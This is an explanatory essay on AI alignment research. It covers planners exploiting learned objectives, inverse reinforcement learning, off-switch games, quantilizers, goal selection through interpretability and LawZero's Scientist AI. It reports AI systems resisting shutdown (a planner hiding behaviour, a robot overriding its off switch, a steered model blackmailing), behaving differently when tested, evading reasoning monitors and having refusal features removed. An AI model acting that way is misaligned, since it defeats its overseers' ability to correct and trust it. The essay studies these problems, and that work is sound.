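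The robot could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it deliriously. They would be happy, free of pain, full of praise and always in its company. Byrnes claims only that the cost function gives no strong reason to expect the robot to reject plans of this kind, not that it would choose this exact one.

The third premise concerns planners that search through many options. Suppose a learned cost is right about 999 plans in 1,000 and wrongly gives the remaining one a perfect score. A plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being misjudged. But a planner that compares 800 independent candidates has a 55% chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰) of finding at least one misjudged plan, and it will choose such a plan because of the perfect score. With 8,000 candidates, the chance is above 99.9%. Better search makes the problem worse unless the learned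 cost also improves.

The errors can be in the frozen network or in the critic. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger its social score. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score higher than any real face. The critic becomes unreliable when the planner considers unfamiliar actions, such as releasing a new technology. If the critic wrongly rates one of these plans as excellent, the planner's search will tend to find it.

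Simpler systems provide good evidence for this effect. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) cites researchers who searched for the images that an image classifier rated most highly, and got bizarre pictures. In another case, a program was evolved to win at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It learned to play moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed.

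A planner intelligent enough to understand what its designers meant would not necessarily act on it. It ranks plans by the objective in its code, and that ranking does not use the designers' intentions. It could predict exactly how they would react to a plan and still choose that plan because it scores well on the objective.

LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets and cars, which engineers improve through continual refinement. Byrnes accepts that this works for today's planners, since designers can patch each exploit as they find it. But he expects it to stop working once a planner can predict that people will switch it off for bad behaviour, because a good plan would then include hiding that behaviour. The disagreement is therefore mostly about future systems, since a current planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC does not need a term for kindness in its objective to handle a cup safely.

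### Would more monitoring help?

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies to Byrnes, using the name H-JEPA for LeCun's design. Its main proposal is an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much of a plan's appeal usually comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. Instrumental terms normally dominate when a robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, but people's happiness should matter more when it plans a whole day. If a plan for the day got most of its appeal from extra resources, the controller would detect this and make the system plan again.

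The reply also suggests adding critics that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and psychology, as people understand them. It argues that mixed motives may even be desirable, since a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

These additions might catch a planner that openly seeks power, but they would help less with a wrong social score. The heroin plan scores well almost entirely because of the social terms, so the controller would have no reason to reject it unless it detected that the situation was new. The extra critics are also learned networks, so the planner can search for their errors too. An exploit would have to satisfy all of them at once, which is harder, but they might make the same errors if they learned from similar data.

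The reply acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that people disagree about ethics. One commenter set aside the disagreement by imagining that only one person's opinion counted, and still had no idea what code to write.

Other commenters on Byrnes's post pointed out that the social score would probably read the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce some errors but saw new difficulties. The people rating situations would have to understand the system's representation of those situations, including how it distinguishes someone who feels physically well from someone who is content. The world model also keeps learning, so its representation changes, while the cost function that reads it must stay fixed. As a result, a guardrail that recognises a child now might not recognise one next year.

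Byrnes has been looking for a solution in the human brain. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers copying two human drives, the desire for other people to feel good and the desire for their approval. On its own, the first leads back to the heroin drips. The second could counteract it, because people who want approval often come to take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes. But this effect may depend on some chance of being caught. Byrnes reports that the temptation to lie brings to mind being found out, and a far more powerful system might see no plausible way for that to happen, so the problem remains unsolved.

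### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If designers can't write down what people want, a system might work it out by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated in 2000, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A planner can then use that reward as its objective.

Since people make mistakes, most versions assume that they usually, but not always, choose what they value more. Suppose a person carrying water walks round the rug nine times out of ten, although crossing it would be quicker. The Bradley–Terry model, with an extra number b, gives the probability of going round as

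1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is how much more the person values going round, and b is how reliably the person acts on their values. A probability of 90% means that b × d is about 2.2. If b is 1, then d is 2.2, and the robot should go round the rug too.

But the recordings reveal only the product of b and d. If b is 0.1, the person cares ten times as much about the rug and is very careless. If b is −1, d is −2.2, so the person wants to cross the rug but reliably avoids it. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so more recordings won't show which is correct.

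Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a set of values combined with a way of turning values into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who values doing exactly what they did. It also fits a perfectly irrational person with the opposite values, and a person who has no values and follows a fixed rule.

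When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails here, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The true account, which includes ordinary human values and the biases that interfere with them, is probably more complicated.

The proof doesn't rule out learning what another person wants. People do it constantly by assuming that others resemble them and that regret is a sign of a mistake. Designers can build in similar assumptions, but they can't get them from the recorded behaviour. If an assumption is wrong, the planner will treat some of people's mistakes as things they want, and may get very good at repeating those mistakes.

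### A robot that is unsure what people want

Assistance games go further by keeping the planner uncertain about its objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues describe a person and a robot that share an objective only the person knows. The robot treats everything the person does as evidence about that objective, so it has a reason to watch, to ask questions, and sometimes to let the person stop it.

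*The Off-Switch Game*, from the same group, analyses the last of these. Suppose the robot is considering an action that the person would value at +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- **Act without asking.** The average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the action and leave the off switch to the person.** A well-informed person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −10, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

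The robot does best by leaving the decision to the person, even though nobody gave it a separate rule about obeying the off switch.

The result depends on the person being a better judge than the robot. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability m, leaving the decision to them is worth 6 − 10m, which is better than acting without asking only if m is below 40%. As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates less human error. A robot that is 99% sure the action is worth +10 expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10m from leaving the decision to the person, so it will ignore a person who is wrong more than 1% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified.

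Ryan Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a robot that is uncertain about a person's objective may still be unsafe. The robot starts with a range of objectives that the person might have, and its designers could get that range wrong. Suppose every objective in the range concerns speed or spills, but a cat is asleep on the floor. When the person reaches for the off switch to protect the cat, the robot sees that its route is fast and won't cause a spill. Continuing fits every objective it knows about, so it concludes that the person has made a mistake.

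The off switch therefore fails in the situation where people need it most, when the designers have made an error that the robot can't detect. Carey argues that a robot should obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, carefully checked part of the program works correctly. An assistance game requires the whole description of possible objectives to be good enough.

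For years, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, because the robot has to plan while considering every objective the person might have. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger game, in which an assistant helps someone build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. Their method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and search. The assistant plans using a network's predictions of what the person will do next and how valuable each action will be.

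AssistanceZero did better than assistants trained by standard RL or by imitation, and real people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that the approach can be useful outside toy problems. It provides little evidence about Carey's objection, because the designers had prepared for the kind of goals people had, and a misplaced block does no lasting harm. The training also used reward in simulated games, so the method combines reward training with planning.

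### Searching less hard

If a planner does harm by finding rare plans that score too high on its objective, designers can make it search less thoroughly. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, introduced in 2015, does this by picking at random from the top-scoring few per cent of a base distribution of plans, such as the ones people would make.

A quantilizer with a 5% cutoff chooses from the top-scoring plans that together have a probability of 5% in the base distribution. Rescaling that total to 100% multiplies each plan's probability by 20, so no harmful plan can become more than 20 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, whatever the flaws in the objective. In the earlier example, where the learned cost is wrong about one plan in 1,000, the quantilizer has at most a 2% chance of choosing a bad plan, compared with over 99.9% for a planner that picks the top-scoring plan out of 8,000.

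The planner performs less well because it picks a plan from somewhere in the top 5% instead of the best one. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. If the robot makes ten successive choices this way, a harmful sequence could become 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely. Choosing a whole policy at once avoids this, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations they cover.

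SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig, drops maximisation altogether. In its 2024 introduction, the project gives a planner an "aspiration", such as bringing home five apples on average, and the planner treats seven as a miss just like three. The basic method works as follows:

1. For each action, the program uses the world model to calculate the lowest and highest average totals that could follow.
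2. It picks one action that leads to the target or less and one that leads to the target or more.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. It sets a new target for the situation it reaches, and repeats.

In the project's example, apples come in packs of three, and the agent can buy one or two packs. Walking to the market always works, so the agent can get an average of anywhere from three to six apples that way. The bus arrives in time on only two-thirds of trips, so taking it gives an average of two to four. If the target is five, the agent can walk, then buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3, for an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 3 = 5.

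The project includes a proof that the agent meets any feasible target on average, provided the world model is correct. But the agent could still produce extreme outcomes that average out to the target. For example, an agent asked to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Aspirations are attractive mainly because many policies usually meet the target, whereas very few achieve a maximum, so designers can choose gentler policies.

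It is not obvious how to do so. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. With a simple measure meant to discourage extreme actions, the agent picked six on each of the first two days. With a similar measure, it did nothing for four days and then had to rush. When the researchers added the two measures together, it still picked six on the first day. The project has since worked on measures that account for more of the future, but as of spring 2024 it had tested its software only in simple simulations.

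Limiting the search also makes a planner less useful. Byrnes thinks there may be a promising idea in keeping a planner close to familiar plans, but warns that obvious versions would stop it from learning new things or doing research. Companies build planners to find solutions that people have missed, so they will be tempted to loosen the limits.

### Checking plans before acting

Another safeguard is to leave the planner's search unrestricted but block any plan that hasn't been shown to be safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe three parts of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will satisfy the specification.

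If a task matters enough, it can outweigh a guardrail cost. If delivering the tea quickly were worth 10 points, the robot in the first example would pass the cup over the child. A verifier would reject that plan however many points it earned. The specification also doesn't need to capture everything people value. The rule "The cup never passes within 50 cm of a person's head" rules out one kind of accident without defining kindness.

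The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hurting anyone, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The real risk could then be as high as about 1%. SatisfIA's guarantee also depends on an accurate world model, and current models are far from accurate enough. They often fail to guide a robot arm through a simple pick-and-place task.

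Dalrymple and colleagues present their framework as a research programme, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to pursue it. Finding the proofs looks easier than it did in 2024, because AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. Writing the specifications is harder to automate, because people have to decide what counts as harm. Engineers can define a safe speed for a robot arm near a person, but nobody has an equally precise definition of manipulation.

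## Can goals be chosen from what a system has already learned?

Nobody has defined manipulation precisely enough for a verifier to check, but a language model trained on millions of conversations has some concept of it. In January 2024 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, proposed that designers let a system learn about the world by any method that works, then make one of its learned concepts its goal. He called this "goals selected from learned knowledge". One version, telling a language-model agent what to do in words, is already in everyday use. The versions that edit a network directly have worked only in narrow experiments.

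Herd compares reward training to teaching an alien about kindness by showing it examples. The alien might settle on something close but wrong, such as charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could point out when it was thinking of kindness, and a teacher who shared a language with it could use the word. Similarly, if the kitchen robot already had separate concepts for "the person has their water" and "the cup is on the table", its designers could choose which one to make its goal. They can't make that choice by rewarding ordinary deliveries.

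Herd also expects prediction to produce better concepts than reward does, because a prediction can be wrong in thousands of details while a reward is a single number. This opinion is widely shared, but Herd could not cite a rigorous comparison.

### Changing what a critic values

Herd drew on existing proposals, including one from Steven Byrnes. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes (2023) imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as the brain does. One part of it produces thoughts, including plans, and a critic gives each thought a value. A critic can value a concept even when this makes little sense. Someone who hears the person they most admire call the moon wonderful may start gazing at it, collect moon-themed cards and oppose any villain who wants to blow it up. Byrnes proposes doing something similar to an AGI with the concept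 of human flourishing:

1. The designers train the system until it has the concept, which it needs in order to understand people who mention it.
2. They look for the internal activity that represents the concept, for example by playing videos in which someone says "human flourishing" and recording what becomes active.
3. They check that they haven't found a different concept, such as a person saying those words in a video.
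4. They edit the critic so that this activity gets a very high value, and perhaps set all other values to zero.

In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Herd describes the same plan as evoking a concept in the part of the system that learns, then setting the weights that connect that concept to the critic.

Suppose the kitchen robot's critic multiplies the strength of each concept in a plan by a weight and adds up the results. Rewards for dry floors have set the weight to 1 for "the floor is dry" and 0 for "the person has their water". The designers then swap the two weights.

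| Plan | "The person has their water" | "The floor is dry" | Value before the edit | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup to the table | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Empty the cup into the sink | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot knows as much about cups and sinks as before, but it now prefers to deliver the water.

A robot that valued only one concept might neglect its battery, unless it worked out each time how charging would help. Byrnes suggests letting useful steps gain some value from what they lead to. The robot could then come to care about those steps for their own sake. Byrnes hopes, but doesn't claim to know, that the original concept would remain the most valued, because each step gains less value than the thing it leads to.

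The goal that best lets people fix mistakes may be one of the hardest to locate. Byrnes picked human flourishing partly because designers could find it more easily than "I am being helpful and accepting correction". To find the second concept, they would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and a system that was only pretending would act the same way. Herd still prefers a goal of this second type, doing what people mean and checking with them, because it is simpler and lets people fix mistakes later.

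Byrnes has no strong reason to think the plan would work or that it would fail. *My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists it as one of two "sketchy plans".

### Redirecting a search

The designers of a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC write its search program themselves, so they know where the objective goes. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) considers a network that has learned to search during training. Designers would find the network's concept of what they want and its search process, then connect the two so that the search looks for ways to bring about what the concept describes. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

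The method assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and that its search is general enough to work for a different goal. If both assumptions hold, designers can set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training produced the one they intended, but they still have to choose the right one. Wentworth expects that they would need to express the target in the network's internal terms instead of finding it ready-made, and to repeat the edit as training continued. "What the user intends" may be easier to express this way than "human values". Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

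The second assumption is doubtful. The chess engine Stockfish combines a general search with knowledge that is useful only for winning. If its programmers wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible, they could keep the search, but its method of evaluating positions and its tables of solved endgames would be little help. A trained network may be similarly hard to redirect. If it considers ten plans and takes the best, most of its computation may go into producing those ten, so changing how it ranks them would leave it choosing among plans that suited the old goal. A more general search might create new shortcuts for each goal, but training on one goal does little to encourage that ability. Wentworth points out that if dangerous intelligence requires a redirectable search, a network without one may be less of a threat.

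### Stating the goal in words

Designers of an agent built on a language model can refer to a concept by name instead of searching for it. A program puts the goal in the model's prompt, the model proposes actions and evaluates them against the goal, and the program carries out the chosen action and repeats the process. The kitchen robot's instruction might be "Bring the person water, and ask before doing anything you can't undo." The model learned the word "undo" from text, so nobody has to define it. Unlike constitutional training, this method doesn't need RL to convey the rule.

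Herd thinks agents of this kind are a far more likely source of danger than goals that emerge inside a language model during training, but also the most promising to align. People can read and change the goal, and review the agent's written reasoning. Herd would combine this with fine-tuning, careful checks on the wording and some human supervision.

The weakness is that the model reading the instruction already has its own tendencies. Arghal and colleagues told their maze agent to reach a goal square, but it sometimes went to collect a useless key. The models in the trading-job experiments sometimes quoted their charter and then broke it. An agent could also reason about its instructions, decide that it had misunderstood its purpose, and start pursuing something else with no change to its weights. Developers can repeat the user's goal in the prompt to keep the agent on task, but this doesn't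 correct an agent that has misread the goal.

### Does reward training select goals too?

One reply to Herd is that RL from human feedback also selects goals from what a model has already learned. If the Bayesian description of RL with a drift penalty is right, this training only changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already give.

Herd agreed, and thought it would be true even if the Bayesian description were wrong. But human feedback selects a vague and possibly dangerous goal, roughly to do whatever people like in situations similar to those in training. Herd suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for the proposal.

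In the insecure-code experiments, nobody chose which lesson the model would take from its examples. Designers could make that choice by selecting a concept directly instead of relying on examples, provided they could tell the candidate concepts apart inside the model.

### Moving a goal inside a small network

Experiments on small game-playing networks have tested whether a network contains a goal that can be changed. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that had misgeneralised because it represented something that only partly matched the intended goal. They changed where the network went by editing a few of its internal channels, which are grids of numbers that track features of the maze. This is a small-scale example of retargeting, but a place in a maze is a far simpler target than those Herd and Wentworth have in mind.

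*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a harder experiment, in which researchers used RL to train a network with 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Many of these tasks depend on others, so the researchers hoped the agent would learn a general ability to plan.

The researchers first trained probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's view of the game and not its internal activity. A player holding an axe beside a tree will probably gather wood, so the probes' success was not evidence of an internal goal. Adding the patterns the probes had found to the agent's internal activity didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

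Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on 12 narrower rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task. When the researchers transplanted the weights for two tasks, the agent generally pursued both.

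The agent seems to have had a collection of reflexes, each tied to a particular task, rather than a general search that could take any goal. The researchers also used reward to find the right weights, so their method still depended on it. They cite other work on an RL agent that does plan internally, searching both forwards and backwards, but the game it plays has only one goal. Networks can therefore learn to search, but nobody in this line of work has redirected such a search to a new goal.

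### Steering language models

Language models have a much wider range of concepts to choose from. Researchers can steer a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity while it runs. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When each question came with a statement that the user planned to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that detected harm combined with features for refusal to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

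The edit controlled one tendency precisely, but it also removed a safeguard, making the model more useful to people who had said they meant harm. It didn't give the model a new goal. Herd considers this kind of steering only loosely related to selecting a goal, because a language model has no separate critic in which to store one.

Finding the right feature is harder than this success suggests. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a later edition of *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. They were active in similar texts and made similar words more likely. Weakening one changed the answer to "Red", but weakening the other didn't change the answer. The second feature turned out to represent the codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, weakening that feature made the model give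 the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to have an effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 knew about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts in which it was most active | 0.457 |
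| Those texts and the words it favoured | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influenced | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Information about what each feature influenced improved scores, but even the best score was closer to chance than to perfect. Designers who chose a goal by its appearance could easily connect a critic to the wrong concept.

Choosing the wrong feature could be a serious mistake. Goel and colleagues also tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature connected to acting on desperation made it blackmail, while strengthening the others, which were connected to talking about desperation, had no effect. A robot's designers would likewise have to separate "the person has their water" from "someone is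 describing a person who has their water".

Steering can also expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it could recognise them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted the model's internal pattern for being tested. Designers who edit a model's goal would need this kind of check, because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test.

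### What researchers can now read from a model

All the versions that edit a network depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to translate internal activity into sentences. One copy of a language model describes the activity, and a second copy reconstructs the activity from that description. Both copies are trained with RL to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

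According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the method showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. It also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of the model to answer English questions in other languages. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

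Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, researchers used it to show that a model's multi-step reasoning relies on a small set of concepts the model can put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October edition of *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by discarding some of the noisiest data used to build it. Herd would want to select the kind of concepts that a model can name and reason with.

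Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus away from explaining networks completely. The team now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

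Improving and testing monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity is also more urgent because models may reveal less of their thinking in what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These changes weaken one of the main safeguards in Herd's plan for language-model agents, which is to have people or other models read what the agent writes.

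Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change of direction, which Nanda and colleagues described in December 2025. Some researchers still hope to understand whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network made sense, but 99–100% did after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding single neurons is only a start towards finding a concept as complex as human flourishing.

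Selecting a goal also requires more accuracy than monitoring. A monitor that catches 80% of bad plans is useful alongside other safeguards, but a critic connected to a concept that is 80% right will steer every decision the system makes, including those where the concept is wrong.

### When the concept stops fitting

A concept such as human flourishing is a bundle of associations that usually occur together. The kitchen robot's concept of a person having their water might combine a cup within reach, a person who is no longer thirsty and a person who looks pleased. If the robot later learns about intravenous drips, it will discover that someone can be hydrated without having a cup or being pleased. It then has to decide which part of the concept it cares about, and the designers' edit doesn't determine which. Byrnes admits that the plan gives designers no control over how the system resolves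 such cases.

Byrnes is less worried that a system would deceive itself into believing it had achieved its goal. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be brainwashed into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that plan by what they care about now. This argument applies to deliberate sabotage of a concept, but the concept could still drift as the system learned. The designers could freeze the network to prevent that, but then it could no longer learn.

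A planner that searches widely will also find situations that strongly activate the concept but aren't what people meant, just as it finds errors in a learned cost. Herd expects learned concepts to generalise better than goals built through reward, particularly in systems that understand language. That is plausible for ordinary new situations, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, but better generalisation gives much less protection against a search that picks the most extreme case out of thousands.

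The edit is also hard to time, because the system has to understand the concept before designers can select it, but they need to act before it can hide its thoughts or resist. If the system had already learned to conceal its aims, designers might connect the critic or search to a decoy. Byrnes suggests keeping the system isolated and perhaps starting with prediction alone. Current language models make this look more feasible, since they learn a lot about people from text before any training as agents.

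Herd accepts that nobody can fully know a network's concepts, and that the meaning of those concepts changes if any part of the network keeps learning. Herd therefore expects developers to keep direct control of their systems and keep correcting the goal, rather than choose one and leave the system to pursue it.

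## Can a useful system do without goals of its own?

Designers can make serious mistakes whether they write a goal, infer it or select it from what a system has learned. Some researchers would therefore prefer a capable system with no goals, which could answer questions, forecast events or check the plans of other AIs. This approach has two problems. A forecast can change the event it describes, and a short program can turn a good forecaster into an agent.

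### Why intelligence may not require goals

Many writers on AI risk have assumed that a superintelligent system would have to pursue a goal. They often rely on coherence arguments, which are based on the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. Someone who prefers tea to water, water to coffee and coffee to tea might pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with the original drink. An intelligent system would avoid such losses, so it should act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value.

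In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) replies that these arguments apply only to a system that already has preferences. A programmer can write an algorithm that chooses actions without rating their consequences, and making the algorithm more intelligent doesn't necessarily change that. One commenter pointed out that even a screwdriver can be described as maximising something, so describing a system this way doesn't show that it has goals.

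Shah lists three kinds of system that might be capable without pursuing one long-term goal:

- **A policy with common sense.** People tell it what to do in ordinary language. It doesn't stop them from changing their minds, because it understands that they wouldn't want it to.
- **A corrigible system.** It accepts correction from the people responsible for it.
- **Comprehensive AI services.** Many limited systems share the work. One might write a plan covering the next hour, while another carries out a step and leaves instructions for the next.

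In the comments, Steven Byrnes added the idea of an oracle that searches its world model for a fixed number of steps without considering the effects of its answer. It couldn't deceive people deliberately, because that requires predicting how they will react. He also suggested a world model that people could browse like an encyclopedia.

Shah says that nobody has ruled out any of these, but doesn't claim to know how to build them. Designers could turn some of them back into goal-directed systems, for example by having one maximise "following orders without doing anything people would call crazy". Shah wants to avoid that, because a small error in the goal could again be disastrous.

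### Why people may build agents anyway

Shah still expects superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, for economic reasons. People use AI to get things done. In principle, a manager could choose a task each morning and have the AI plan only for that day. But if the AI makes better decisions than the manager, leaving decisions to the manager gives worse results. A system that pursues an outcome can also find methods that no person has demonstrated, such as AlphaGo's unexpected 37th move in a 2016 Go game against Lee Sedol.

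Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools, which only supply information for people to act on. Agents can act faster because they don't have to wait for a person's approval. In share trading, where prices can change within milliseconds, a tool that needs approval will lose to a program that trades by itself. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because learning involves decisions about which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. A system that learns to make these decisions well should improve faster than one given fixed data.

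Commercial development has largely gone the way Branwen expected. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Montreal, says the leading companies are increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. However, decisions about how to learn or think can serve very short-term goals, as Cohen and Hutter pointed out about imitators.

Systems without goals have problems of their own. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's post, was about equally pessimistic about both approaches. Researchers have theory about goal-directed agents but hardly any about corrigible ones. Competition may push designers to make the alternatives more and more like agents. Most of the alternatives also depend on people to keep giving instructions, and people can be corrupted, manipulated or unable to cooperate.

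Shah was more optimistic, partly because developers could come to see that a system that might cause a catastrophe isn't efficient. Shah also asked why a goal supplied by people would avoid human weaknesses. Dai answered that the goal could be to do what idealised people would want, which would still hold if the real people were later corrupted. Shah accepted that this could be an advantage of goal-directed systems.

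### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, which the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to predict agents accurately without becoming an agent itself.

The first step in the design, called contextualisation, separates facts from claims in the training data. Direct measurements and proved theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. The system would learn that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but it would not learn the claim itself as a fact.

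The Explainer model then proposes statements that could account for the records, and the Predictor model estimates the probability that each is true. If a record contains a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true. For example, if 90 out of 100 web pages repeat a myth, a base model will tend to repeat it too. Scientist AI would compare explanations for the 90 pages, and might infer that they were copied from one another and that the myth has only a 2% chance of being true.

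Training aims to bring the Predictor's answers close to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one would get by starting with a broad range of explanations and updating correctly on all the data. The developers must never adjust the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

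A separate program, the guardrail, uses the Predictor to decide which answers to release. Designers name a harmful event, and the guardrail calculates

added risk = log(odds of harm if released) − log(odds of harm if withheld)

If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the added risk is about 0.70. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer. It could check another AI's proposed actions the same way.

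Small risks can still accumulate. Fifty answers that each add 0.1 would all pass, but together they would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 60% if their effects simply added up. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, though they leave the details to later work. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safer, which may not be true in an emergency.

### How strong is the safety argument?

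Bengio and colleagues prove the following limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk even with the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

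They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be limited because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

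The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and in a neural network they usually aren't, because the same weights produce every answer. If one mistaken idea, such as "gradual persuasion is harmless", caused all 10,000 errors and had a 1% chance of arising, there would be a 1% chance of getting all 10,000. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of training can change a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors matched changes that training hardly penalises. They say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar accuracy, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

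The argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero, which started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, had not demonstrated a working product as of November 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that month that LawZero planned to show its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

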